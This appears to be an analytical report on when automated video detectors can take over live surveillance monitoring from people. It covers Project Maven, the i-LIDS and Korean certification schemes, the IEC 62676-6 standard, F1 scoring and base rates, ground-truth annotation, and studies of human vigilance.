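# When can machines take over live video monitoring? Defining and testing the reliability of automated event detection

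## What a video watch is and what handing it over means

Live video monitoring means watching camera footage as it arrives and raising the alarm when something needs a response. Councils use it for town centres, road operators for tunnels and motorways, companies for their fences, and armed forces for the ground beneath their drones. Traditionally, it required a person in front of a screen. Software can now detect people, vehicles and some kinds of behaviour in video, so anyone who runs a video watch has to decide whether the person can stop looking, and what evidence should support that decision.

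### The steps of the watch

Live video monitoring has five steps. Video arrives, someone notices an event, judges what it is and reports it, and other people respond. An event is an occurrence in the video that the watcher has to report. Before any test of people or machines, somebody has to define in writing which occurrences count as events.

A log entry in *EOY Performance Review* (Graham, 2026), from the control room that serves Huntingdonshire and Cambridge, shows the whole sequence. At 03:29 on 23 February 2026, operators saw three boys wandering along Huntingdon High Street. They suspected that the boys were missing and checked with the police, who had a report of missing children that matched the operators' descriptions. The operators kept the cameras on the group until officers arrived, and the officers chased and caught the boys and took them home. The operators had seen no offence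 on camera and based their suspicion on the hour and how young the boys looked.

The London borough of Enfield has a larger control room of the same kind. Enfield Council's *Enfield Public Safety Centre (EPSC) Annual performance report* for 2025–26 lists three operators and a supervisor, with more staff at peak times, for 1,123 connected cameras, 412 of them in the street. That is about 374 cameras per operator. The staffing contract requires operators to patrol the cameras by calling up one view after another, so at any moment nobody is viewing most of the cameras' pictures. Enfield has a continuous human watch, in which a person views live video throughout, for the room as a whole but hardly at all for any single camera.

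Much of the work also starts with information from outside the control room. Enfield's staff logged 11,940 incidents in the year and classed 49% of them as proactive, meaning operator-generated. The rest came from outside, often over the police radio. Two years earlier the proactive share was 66%. The share is lower in Lincoln, where City of Lincoln Council's *Public Safety and Emergencies* page reports over 9,000 incidents in 2025, of which the camera team proactively monitored over 2,500. Even these shares may overstate how much operators find themselves, because control rooms use "proactive" loosely. One of the "pro-active" arrests in Graham's review began when a pub phoned to warn about a drunk customer who was about to drive.

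A drone-video team follows the same steps, but with several people to one video feed. RAND, a research institute that advises the US Air Force, described the crew in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012). One analyst watches the video without a break. Another talks to the pilot, the camera operator and the ground unit that the flight supports, and a supervisor oversees both analysts. RAND found the opposite trade-off in camera control rooms, where street cameras are cheap and operators can tolerate regular misses. Drones are expensive, and a miss can endanger the troops below.

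### Drone video and the pressure to automate

Published figures for the size of a drone-video team range from three to 30 people, and they probably count different things. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (Government Executive, 2017), which drew on an interview with Lieutenant General John Shanahan, then a director of defence intelligence at the Pentagon, describes teams of three analysts. A year later, Scott Clouse, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the defence trade outlet C4ISRNET that "in some instances" up to 30 people were looking at one feed to avoid missing anything.

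RAND's report helps to reconcile the two. Official standards called for a crew of seven, though the larger sites usually worked with three or four. The Air Force allowed for 30 video analysts to keep one patrol going day and night, enough to cover every shift as well as leave and illness. Filling seven seats for all 168 hours of a week takes about 29 people working 40 hours each. Clouse may therefore have been giving the size of the whole roster, although his words taken literally describe people in the room at the same time. The most plausible reading is that three or four people worked at a time, from a roster of up to 30.

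The first reason for wanting to replace these people is the volume of video. RAND put collection over Iraq and Afghanistan at more than 10,000 hours a month, and new wide-area cameras that could each do the work of dozens of ordinary ones were on the way. If the Air Force had staffed every new view like an old one, it would have needed up to 117,000 people by 2015, a third of its active-duty strength. RAND called this a fictitious "scare number", but the workload was growing. Towns have a milder version of the problem. In Stockton Council's *Community Safety CCTV* figures, movable street cameras rose from 320 to 521 between 2020–21 and 2023–24 while the number of officers per shift stayed at four, so each officer's share went from 80 cameras to 130.

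The other reason is how much of people's time the work takes. Government Executive reported that about 60% of battlefield video was benign, shot while the aircraft flew to or from the place of interest, and Shanahan said that analysts spent 80% of their time on mundane tasks that came with staring at the video. AIwire (2017) quoted him as saying that they sat at a screen for six to 11 hours at a time, which is far longer than people can sustain attention well. Part of that 80% was clerical, however, because analysts typed what they saw into spreadsheets by hand. Software that filled in the spreadsheets would have saved hours, but analysts would still have had to watch the video.

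The Pentagon's answer was Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set up on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video, starting with algorithms that detect objects, classify them and issue alerts. Those are very different ambitions, and the people in charge aimed to augment. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or perhaps three times as much work. Cukor's immediate list held 38 classes of objects but no events. Detecting a truck is easier than detecting that it has stopped beside a road at night so that someone can bury something.

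RAND returned to the subject in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that artificial intelligence and machine learning do not solve the analysts' problem on their own. The tools help if the Air Force implements them properly and pairs them with people who have the right skills and training. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) added that analysts should learn to anticipate how a system fails, and that the Air Force should plan for the loss of skills that people stop practising. Both reports deal with intelligence analysis as a whole, a wider job than watching a feed, so neither settles whether a machine could take over the watching.

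Until recently, the Air Force also tied each analyst to one aircraft and judged the work largely by the number of products. Carriere, in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*, reports that in 2025 the service completed a move, begun in 2019, to "analysis and exploitation teams". Each team receives a problem to solve and uses any relevant sources, including satellites and published material, with some help from automation. Carriere doesn't say how many people still watch live video, so the article, an official Air Force account, is poor evidence that machines have replaced them.

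An insider's view from the following year suggests that they mostly have not. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the US agency for imagery), credits Maven with moving analysts from exhaustive scanning to supervision. But Pierson finds that US organisations still analyse imagery largely by hand and treat automation as advice, even where models outperform people. Pierson blames institutions for this and considers the technology mature. It may be mature for finding vehicles and ships, but detecting events in live video with nobody watching needs separate tests.

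### Four roles for a machine

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what people do with its output. It can hold any of four roles.

An automated detector can mark recordings for later review. Nobody relies on it as events happen, and an investigator who suspects it missed something can go back to the full recording.

Detection software can prompt a person who is already watching. The Air Force tried this with software called real time analytics, which Edwards Air Force Base described as a possible assistant to video analysts. If the software misses something, the analyst may still see it.

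In an unattended watch, no person views the video unless the machine raises an alarm. A person still checks each alarm before anyone acts on it, a step called verification. Burglar alarms have long worked this way, and Enfield's control room also serves as a receiving centre for them. Verification protects against false alarms but not misses, because the person checking never sees an event that triggers no alarm.

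Finally, it can act without verification, for example by locking a gate or closing a road. A false alarm then has consequences before anyone has checked the video.

This report is about machines that raise alarms while nobody watches the video. Product tests have not always distinguished this role from prompting a guard who is also watching. For example, the i-LIDS scheme, run by the British Home Office's science centre, CAST, evaluated event detectors either for "Event Recording", where the detector triggers a recording, or for "Operational Alert", where it monitors a scene live. As worded, "Operational Alert" covers both detectors that work alongside a guard and detectors that work alone.

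A team can also drift from prompting into an unattended watch without deciding to. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, a Military.com article, describes the idea behind Maven as a first pass by software, after which analysts spend more time confirming highlighted findings and less time discovering things themselves. If analysts come to look only at the highlighted stretches, the rest of the video is already on unattended watch, whatever the official procedure.

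### The basic measures

Six measures describe how such a machine performs and the setting it works in. The examples in the table all use one invented camera on the north fence of a warehouse. The event is a person crossing the fence. In 1,000 hours of video there are 20 crossings, and the machine raises 60 alarms, 18 of them for real crossings.

| Measure | Meaning | On the north fence |
|---|---|---|
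| Recall | Share of real events that the machine detected; one minus recall is the miss rate | 18 of 20 crossings, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that correspond to real events | 18 of 60 alarms, or 30% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms per camera per hour | 42 in 1,000 hours, or 0.042, about one a day |
| Time to detection | Delay between the start of an event and the alarm | A man starts to climb at 02:14:00 and the alarm sounds at 02:14:08: eight seconds |
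| Base rate | Real events per camera-hour | 20 in 1,000 hours, or 0.02, about one every two days |
| Operating point | The alarm threshold in use, which fixes one pair of recall and false-alarm rate | At a lower threshold the machine would catch 19 crossings and raise 200 false alarms |

Precision is the treacherous one, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the machine. Write R for recall, b for the base rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

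precision = (R × b) / (R × b + f).

With the numbers above, precision is 0.018 / 0.060, or 30%. Incidents are rarer in Enfield, which logs about 29 per street camera per year, or 0.0033 per camera-hour. If the same machine, at the same threshold, kept its recall and false-alarm rate there, its precision would fall to roughly 7%, and about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. A supplier can therefore quote a high precision just by testing on video with many incidents.

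Real base rates are hard to find, and incident logs give only a rough idea of them, partly because they leave out events that everyone missed. Graham's 910 cameras produced 3,653 incidents in a year, about four per camera. Enfield's figure is between 10 and 11 per camera, averaged over all of its cameras and not just those in the street. The gap may reflect quieter streets, but it may equally reflect differences in what staff record. Litter and drug debris are Enfield's second-largest category, while Graham's tables have no heading for litter.

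The number of false alarms operators must answer is the rate per camera multiplied by the number of cameras. One false alarm a day may be tolerable from a camera on the north fence, but the same rate across Enfield's 1,123 cameras would give three operators 47 false alarms an hour.

### When a figure becomes a reliability milestone

A reliability milestone is a level of tested performance that the machine must reach before a person gives up a duty. A figure such as 90% recall becomes a milestone only when whoever sets it also specifies the event, the conditions, the level of proof and the duty that ends.

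A milestone for the north fence could define the event as a person crossing the fence, and the conditions as this camera as mounted, by day and night, in dry weather and rain. The proof would be a test showing, with 95% confidence, that the machine's recall is at most five percentage points below that of the guards on the same task, with no more than one false alarm a day. The guards' measured performance is the human baseline. The five points are the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall the owner will accept, which the owner sets before the test. Once the machine passes, the guards stop viewing this camera continuously and look at it only when an alarm sounds.

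A decision needs all of these parts. If the event is not specified, a detector that finds people walking past can pass as one that finds people climbing over. If the conditions are not stated, a result from dry summer days may be applied to a wet night in November. The level of proof matters because a score of 18 out of 20 could owe a good deal to luck. Cukor's hope that one analyst would do the work of two or three was a reasonable aim for a programme, but it set no limit on misses and released nobody from any particular duty. RAND had identified this gap in 2012, when it looked ahead to "nonhuman" eyes on the video and noted that the speed and accuracy such systems would need were not yet fully understood.

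The duty needs the most careful wording, because watchers do more than notice events. About half of Enfield's incidents are reported to the operators from outside. For those incidents, even if a machine noticed every event on every camera, someone would still have to listen to the police radio, find the person the caller described, and follow that person from camera to camera until officers arrived.

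## Defining events and certifying detectors

The written definition of an event must be clear enough that two people who watch the same video will agree on whether the event happened, and when. It must specify when the event starts and ends, where it has to occur, and what is excluded. An experienced guard will know roughly what "report anything significant" means, but that instruction is too vague to score a test. If a van stops outside the gate for half a minute and drives off, one guard will report it and another won't, and the instruction gives no way to decide who was right.

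### Turning "significant" into a rule

The British i-LIDS scheme shows how much an aim can change when it is turned into a scoring rule. Its user guide, the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), describes the aim of one test as finding "suspiciously parked vehicles". The scoring rule, which does not mention suspicion, requires a vehicle to stop in a marked no-parking zone and stay there without moving for more than 60 seconds. The zone is outlined on a still from each camera. The event starts when the 60 seconds are up and ends when the vehicle moves off. The rule excludes vehicles that were already standing in the zone when the clip began.

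Two people with a stopwatch can agree on all of that, but the rule no longer matches what a guard would report. A parked ambulance counts, and the index to the footage has a label for it, but a van that stops for 45 seconds to let out four men with crowbars does not count. Another event covers a person getting out of the vehicle, but only after the parking alarm, so a driver who gets out after 20 seconds and walks away never triggers it.

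The numbers in such rules are choices too. *PASS-CCTV* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the definitions used in South Korea's certification scheme, which the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) runs. KISA treats a bag as abandoned when a person puts it down and disappears, and times the event at ten seconds after the bag touches the ground. Under Britain's i-LIDS, the owner has to leave the area and stay away for more than 60 seconds. If a traveller puts down a suitcase, walks out of view to read the departure board and comes back after half a minute, an alarm would probably be correct under the Korean rule but would be false under the British one.

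Loitering is even harder to define. KISA defines it as roaming in a specific area for more than ten seconds, which would include someone looking for a house number. Ryu and Kim (2023), in *AI-Based Intelligent CCTV Detection Performance Improvement*, object that walking around or often appearing in one place is not in itself loitering. They also reject the opposite approach, in which a machine learns what is normal and reports everything else, because it overwhelms control-room staff with alarms.

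On the warehouse's north fence, "a person crossing the fence" sounds precise but would still cause arguments. A testable version might read as follows.

| Part of the rule | North fence |
|---|---|
| Event | A person climbs over the fence from outside |
| Start | Both of the climber's feet have left the ground outside |
| End | A foot touches the ground inside |
| Place | The fence between the two corner posts, outlined on a still from the camera |
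| Exclusions | Animals, objects thrown over, and people who touch the fence or drop back outside |

As written, this rule doesn't cover a burglar with bolt cutters, a gap the owner should find before the test. It also leaves unclear whether a contractor who climbs the fence with permission counts as an event. On video the contractor looks like an intruder, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to tell them apart. The owner can count both as events or exclude the contractor's visit from the test, but must decide in advance whether an alarm for the contractor is false. That question was disputed in a French public deployment.

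### Staged events, real events and the people who mark them

Testing a detector against a written rule requires video and a ground truth, the record of which events occurred in that video and when. The quickest way to get both is to hire actors. For the i-LIDS "sterile zone", an empty strip between two security fences, the index distinguishes intruders who walk, run, crawl, roll, drag themselves along the ground or carry a ladder. KISA also stages its events. Slides by Lee, from the agency, describe analysing the problem, then writing a simulated scenario and filming it. According to Jeon and colleagues, KISA films actors from 10 to 30 metres away at six times of day, and half of the videos show rain, snow, fog or other bad weather.

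Testers who stage events know what happened and when. They can also film events that a camera in ordinary use might not record for years. But actors follow a script, and they may be easier to spot than a burglar who has studied the camera. Events are also far more common in staged footage than in real life, which distorts some of the scores.

Real events have neither fault, but they are scarce. On the north fence, it takes about 1,000 hours of video to collect 20 crossings, and somebody has to review all of it to find them. Some sequences in the i-LIDS footage used actors, and the others contained only whatever real events occurred, along with foxes, bats, insects on the lens and shadows through the fence.

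The worst weakness of real footage is that an event gets into the ground truth only if somebody notices it. Suppose two of the 20 crossings happen in thick fog, and both the machine and the person marking the video miss them. The ground truth then lists only the 18 crossings that the machine detected, so its measured recall is 100% instead of 90%. If the machine does detect the two in the fog, the test wrongly counts both alarms as false. An incident log is an even poorer ground truth because it is written during a busy shift.

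The usual protection is to have several people mark the same video. They should work separately, be free to pause and replay, and not see the machine's alarms. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many events they all missed. Suppose one annotator marks 16 crossings, another marks 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second annotator found 12 of the first one's 16, or 75%. If the second annotator finds 75% of all crossings, the 15 marks imply a total of 20, one more than the 19 on the two lists combined. Biologists estimate fish stocks the same way. The method assumes that annotators miss events independently, which fog and dark corners make unlikely, so the true number of missed events is probably higher.

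Where the annotators' lists differ, a third person should check the video against the written rule. A majority vote is quicker, but it can overrule the only annotator who saw a man in the shadows. If the rule itself caused the disagreement, the testers need to rewrite it and mark the whole set again. They can leave truly doubtful cases in the video and neither credit nor penalize alarms on them. They should also check every alarm that matches no marked event, in case the annotators missed something. If the test compares the detector with guards, the guards' unmatched reports need the same check. Otherwise, only the detector can get credit for events the annotators missed.

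Even careful indexing leaves errors. The Home Office took considerable care over the i-LIDS index but still told users that it could not guarantee the contents. NIST, the US standards institute, which runs its own activity-detection evaluations, supplied frame-by-frame annotations for some of the i-LIDS sets.

None of this helps with events that nobody foresaw, such as the three boys wandering through Huntingdon at night. A scriptwriter would probably not have thought of them, and an annotator with a list of defined events would have left them unmarked. Testers can at least ask annotators to mark anything else they would have reported on a real shift. If they mark many such events, the written rules cover only part of what operators watch for, and a high score on those rules is no reason to stop watching for the rest.

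### The i-LIDS test from start to finish

The Home Office built i-LIDS, a library of CCTV recordings, to make testing faster. Howell (2005) reported in *CCTV image library established* that testing a system in enough places and kinds of weather could take up to a year, by which time newer technology had often overtaken it. With the library, testers could run every product on footage of the same weather in about a day.

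For each event scenario, the Home Office compiled three equivalent sets of video, usually about 24 hours long. Manufacturers and academic researchers, but not site owners, could buy a training set to develop their software and a test set to check it. The Home Office kept the third set, for evaluation, private so that nobody could tune a product to it.

To enter, a manufacturer ran its product on the public test set and submitted the score, which had to be at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2009), an earlier edition, warned that approval for government use required considerably better performance. The sample entry on the application form has a score of 0.59, which would have failed.

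A manufacturer that passed then prepared its product for the scenario, tuning one channel to each camera view, and lent it to the Home Office. Staff played all the tapes in the private set into the product in random order, as if they were live video. They disregarded the first five minutes of each sequence.

Staff counted an alarm as a detection if it came within ten seconds of the start of an event, and ignored any repeats within those ten seconds. They counted later alarms as false. A product that first raised the alarm after 11 seconds was therefore scored with both a miss and a false alarm, even though a guard would still have found the warning useful. When a product gave a burst of false alarms, staff counted no more than one every five seconds. Two events at the same moment required two alarms, but the product did not have to identify which kind of event it had found.

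For parked vehicles, the ten-second window began once the vehicle had been stopped for 60 seconds, so an alarm at 58 seconds counted as false. KISA's window is slightly wider, opening two seconds before the event and closing ten seconds after it.

### What the i-LIDS score rewarded

i-LIDS combined recall and precision into one number:

F1 = (a + 1)rp / (r + ap)

Here r is recall, p is precision and a is the "recall bias", which sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The score is a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that a low value pulls down sharply. Recall has a weight of a/(a + 1) and precision has the rest, so they count equally when a is 1. The score approaches precision as a approaches zero and recall as a becomes very large.

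The Home Office set two values of *a* for each scenario. In the sterile zone, *a* was 0.65 for products that alerted an operator live and 75 for products that only triggered a recording for later review. Two invented systems, each tested on 24 hours of video containing 100 intrusions, show how much difference the choice of *a* makes.

| | Cautious system | Eager system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions detected | 81 | 96 |
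| False alarms | 9 | 64 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Live-alert score, a = 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Recording score, a = 75 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

For live alerts, the system that raises alarms less readily scores much higher, and the one that raises them more readily barely reaches the entry mark. For recording, the second system scores higher. The ranking changes because the two uses have different values of a, so anyone reading an F1 score needs to know which value of a was used.

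For live alerts in the four older event scenarios, the Home Office set a between 0.35 for abandoned bags and 0.65 for the sterile zone, so precision always counted for more than recall. This is reasonable if operators are watching anyway and false alarms mainly waste their attention. i-LIDS had no setting for unattended monitoring, where recall should count for more. Its value for recording, 75, favours recall too heavily for that use, because someone still has to answer every false alarm.

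With the live-alert value for the sterile zone, a product that gave no false alarms could have met the entry requirement at a recall of just 48%.

Because the formula includes precision, the score also depends on the base rate. The cautious system's nine false alarms in 24 hours come to 0.375 an hour. On the north fence, where someone crosses about once every two days, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 4%, and the live-alert score would drop from 0.86 to 0.07. The score of 0.86 applies to a day with a break-in every 15 minutes. A buyer would learn more from the recall and the hourly false-alarm rate, given separately.

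### "Primary", "secondary" and the end of i-LIDS

Products that passed received a class and a place in a catalogue for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure. The Home Office called the highest class of performance "primary", and makers of those products could print the i-LIDS logo in their brochures. "Secondary" was a lower class that still earned approval. Manufacturers took the terms to mean more than this. An item on SecurityInfoWatch about Honeywell's Active Alert software described a primary classification as approval to run "as a standalone system without secondary support".

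The Home Office's meaning is safer because it describes a test result and does not authorize removing anybody. Its guide defines the live-alert role as real-time detection of events "which must be dealt with by a human controller". Even Honeywell's product worked by alerting operators. "Standalone" most likely meant that a site did not need a backup detection system, such as a fence sensor.

Buyers also could not check how good a primary system had to be, because the Home Office kept the pass marks secret. They knew only that a product had exceeded some F1 score. Even with a published mark, they could not have known what share of events a product missed, because very different pairs of recall and precision can produce the same score.

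The scheme then wound down in stages. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a web page since withdrawn, announced that distribution of the video sets would stop after 30 November 2014. Evaluations passed to the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) and to BRE, a testing company. By then, the Home Office had stopped offering its test of tracking a person from camera to camera, for lack of entries. Event detector testing continued for some time, and *Aimetis Symphony passes CPNI video analytics test* (2015), a company announcement, records one success. BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* reports that CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority, has since shut the programme down and planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025, but it names no new scheme.

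### The Korean pass mark and the 2026 standard

South Korea's published pass mark is a detection accuracy of at least 90%, according to Asia Business Daily's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing*. This is almost certainly an F1 score of 0.90, since Jeon and colleagues describe the scheme's measure as an F1 score that weights recall and precision equally. A product with no false alarms could reach that score with a recall of 82%, missing 18 of every 100 intruders. Ryu and Kim counted about 140 certified companies by October 2023, so the certificate can do little to distinguish one supplier from another.

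KISA, like the Home Office, keeps its test footage confidential. Its certification set has 150 videos each for intrusion and loitering, and 50 each for abandonment and arson. KISA releases a small sample for developers, along with a separate collection filmed abroad.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical equipment, has now drawn on both schemes. Part 6 of its *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (IEC 62676-6), published in February 2026, covers the testing and grading of software that analyses live or recorded video. It includes an evaluation method contributed by Korea, scenario definitions from i-LIDS and a catalogue of Chinese test sequences.

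Its main addition is to separate what a product detects from how hard the conditions are. A "core" capability means classifying an object or detecting a simple activity, such as stopping, starting or moving in a given direction. A "complex" capability combines several of these into a scenario, such as loitering, tailgating, a person on the ground or an intrusion across a perimeter. The i-LIDS parked vehicle event is complex in this sense, because it combines a vehicle, a stop, a zone and a length of time. The distinction helps buyers, because a supplier whose software finds vehicles reliably has not yet shown that the software can find parked ones. Some of the complex examples, such as a "potential terrorist attack using a vehicle", will need to be rewritten, as "suspiciously parked" was, before two people could agree on a score.

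"Degrees of difficulty" are the test conditions, which include indoor and outdoor scenes, night, poor light, camera shake, bad weather and objects that partly hide the target. The standard provides a table and formulas for turning the counts into a grade. Someone with a camera on a windy mast can therefore ask for a grade based on shaky video, whereas an i-LIDS certificate was based on a single result for all the conditions in the set.

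Buyers will still need to ask how a detector earned its grade under the standard and what pass mark was used. The standard describes test set-ups both with and without ground truth, and testers cannot calculate recall without it. It also includes "evaluation score threshold examples", which suggests that each testing body will choose its own pass mark. The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies, so two certificates that cite the same standard may not mean the same thing.

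### What a certificate proves about one site

A certificate shows that one version of a product, set up in one way, reached a certain score on one collection of video. Each i-LIDS event set had two or three camera views, which manufacturers knew in advance and could tune their products to. A warehouse owner has a different camera at a different height, and the installer may leave the factory settings unchanged.

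Jeon and colleagues tested their own system on several parts of the KISA collection, which gives some idea of how well a certification score holds for other footage. For intrusion, the system scored 96.7% on the certification set but 89.4% on the videos filmed abroad, just under the pass mark. Loitering fell from 100% to 92.9%, while abandonment and arson rose slightly, so the certification score did not predict whether performance would improve or worsen in a new place. The system misclassified pink bags and military duffel bags, and it mistook street lights flickering in fog for signs of arson. How often a site had that last error would depend on whether it had street lights and how often it was foggy.

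Certificates are still useful as a first filter. A product that fails a certification test with well-placed cameras and actors in plain view is unlikely to do better at the buyer's site, so the buyer can reject it without paying for a trial. The buyer can measure the remaining products' recall and false-alarm rates at the site only by testing them on video recorded there.

None of these certificates is based on a comparison with people, either. In the i-LIDS and Korean tests, the testers score products against the ground truth but don't test guards on the same video. The IEC's contents list includes no test of human watchers. The testers could have added one with little extra work, since they already had the footage and the answers. Without one, a detector that passes at 90% could be better than the guards at one site, who would have scored 70% on the same video, and worse than those at another,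 who would have scored 95%.

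## How well people detect events in live video

In experiments, people watching surveillance video have detected between about 40% and about 85% of the events that researchers asked them to report. Much of that spread comes from differences in how many video feeds people watched, how hard the events were to see and how often they occurred. A site that wants to know whether a detector matches its guards therefore has to measure the guards itself instead of taking a score from the literature. The experiments also show that such measurements can easily mislead.

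### Several screens at once

Tickner and Poulton ran an early experiment in 1973, using simultaneous pictures from prison cameras. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) reports that participants detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with 16. The share of events they missed barely changed between four monitors and nine, but more than doubled between nine and 16.

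How many scenes a person can watch depends on what they show, so nine is not a safe limit for every control room. In *See no evil*, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues describe a later experiment by Stainer's group in which detection fell as the amount of visual information rose, whether it came from one scene or several. If so, nine views of an empty fence could be easier to watch than one view of a railway concourse. People also detected important targets better than minor ones, and the gap widened as the number of scenes grew.

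Working operators may not watch a wall of screens much. Stainer and two colleagues put eye trackers on two operators in the police control room in Dundee, for 15 minutes in each of three shifts. The room had about 100 camera feeds, 47 monitors on the wall and a "spot monitor" for each operator, which could show any camera. Both operators spent more than 90% of their time on the spot monitor, and one never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions. They chose cameras by the time of day, watching nightclubs closely at night and seldom in mid-morning.

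That is only 90 minutes of data from two people. But if other control rooms work the same way, many of the events they miss happen on cameras nobody is viewing. Tickner and Poulton's participants had every picture in front of them, so their scores exclude such misses.

### Ninety minutes in a diamond plant

The most detailed figures for working operators come from Donald's South African doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*. Donald showed a 90-minute video of a diamond-processing plant to 42 CCTV operators and 31 students who had never done the job. They had to report four behaviours associated with theft: picking an object up by hand, kicking it, flicking it with a broom, and swivelling a foot to grind it into the sole of a shoe.

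The video contained 18 of these behaviours, six in each half-hour. Some of the footage was real and some used actors, and each behaviour was visible for two seconds at most. Each participant watched a single screen without a break and named each behaviour aloud. An assistant wrote down the reports and their times, and Donald compared these with a timeline of what was in the video.

On average, the operators detected 55% of the 18 behaviours, with individual totals ranging from four to 17. They also raised about 16 false alarms each, so about six in ten of their reports were wrong. With the students included, the detection rate was 50%.

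Donald then divided the operators by the kind of surveillance their employers did. "Generalists" worked at sites that relied heavily on alarms, where events tended to be large movements, such as a person crawling under a fence. "Specialists" searched the video themselves for small, quick actions.

| Average per person | Students (31) | Generalists (13) | Specialists (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, out of 18 | 7.7 (43%) | 8.0 (44%) | 10.8 (60%) |
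| First half-hour, out of 6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Second half-hour, out of 6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Third half-hour, out of 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| False alarms in 90 minutes | 6.7 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

The generalists did only slightly better than the students and gave three times as many false alarms. They may still be good at their own jobs, because the video showed the kind of work specialists do. A guard's score on video from a different job is therefore poor evidence of how well that guard watches a fence.

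The 50% average also depends partly on which clips Donald chose. After pilot tests, Donald tried to remove clips in which everyone had spotted the behaviour and clips in which hardly anyone could. Donald had also excluded roughly 25 operators, mostly generalists, for giving too many false alarms, so a typical set of employees would probably have given more false alarms than the table shows. The experiment is good evidence that working operators can miss a lot of brief, subtle events and that they differ greatly from one another, but it doesn't establish that people detect half of what happens on camera.

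### Does detection decline over time?

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. Psychologists know it mainly from laboratory tasks in which the signals are brief and barely perceptible. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, errors in these tasks, mostly misses, usually increase quickly at first and then level off within about 30 minutes.

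Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that monotony makes watchers mindless, and another is that sustained attention is hard work that wears people out. Grier and colleagues (2003) challenged the first theory by pointing to a finding that absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task, though they rated it as more demanding. Breaks seem to help whatever the cause. The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* reports an experiment in which short diversions from a task greatly improved people's ability to stay focused on it. A test that makes guards sit through three hours without their normal interruptions could therefore underrate them.

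The diamond-plant video is a better guide to surveillance than faint signals in a laboratory. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) reported no vigilance decrement for the 42 operators as a whole. But the students and generalists got worse after the first half-hour and stayed worse, while the specialists kept up their performance for an hour and then improved.

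The average for all operators therefore combines two opposite trends. When Donald's thesis accounted for the type of work, the operators' detection dipped in the middle half-hour and then recovered. Part of the recovery may reflect a final effort, as Donald suggests, because participants knew that the video would last 90 minutes and could see a clock. A guard two hours into a 12-hour night shift has less reason to make that effort. The numbers are also small, with only 13 generalists and six behaviours in each half-hour.

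Donald's assistants also noted when participants looked away, closed their eyes or stared glassily while reporting nothing. Almost a quarter did so at least once in the first half-hour and 62% in the second, but a third never did. Donald calls this measure crude, but the results suggest that people lose concentration at very different times, which makes any single limit on how long they should watch hard to defend.

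### Where the 20-minute claim comes from

People who sell or write about video analytics often claim that operators stop being effective after about 20 minutes. *The Human Ceiling*, a marketing report from the security company Ambient.ai, says that detection has dropped below acceptable levels by then, citing Mackworth's 1948 research and a 1999 publication it labels "NIJ/Sandia". Security Buyer's *Editor's view* makes a far stronger claim, that operators miss over 90% of the information after 20 minutes, but names no study. Research papers tend to be vaguer. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) says that detection ability drops significantly "after a relatively short period".

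The 1999 publication is Green's guide to security technology for American schools. Green advises schools against paying staff to watch monitors and mentions experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, "20 years ago". Green writes that after 20 minutes most people's attention "has degenerated to well below acceptable levels". The passage gives no detection rate or number of participants, does not define "acceptable", and cites no report of the experiments. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a dial, not video.

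Green's account supports the claim that Sandia tested people who watched monitors for hours and considered them a poor basis for a security system. It does not support a sudden failure at 20 minutes or a 90% loss. In Donald's experiment, the generalists' detections fell the most relative to their own first half-hour, but they still found 36% of the behaviours in the second half-hour. The specialists found more in the third half-hour than in the first. An abstract of another publication on camera monitoring, held by the Office of Justice Programs, puts the drop in vigilance at two hours.

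Buyers should also be wary of the 20-minute figure because nearly any machine will appear to be an improvement if its supplier assumes that guards detect almost nothing for most of a shift.

### Rare events

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it with a simulated luggage-screening task. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

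A test with plenty of events is convenient, but guards would probably do better in it than at work, where they expect fewer. Donald's video had 12 events an hour, more than a real diamond plant would have, while the warehouse's north fence has about one every two days. A detector's fixed threshold doesn't change with how often events are expected, so its recall does not fall just because events become rarer, although its precision does. A test packed with events can therefore make guards look better relative to the machine than they are at work.

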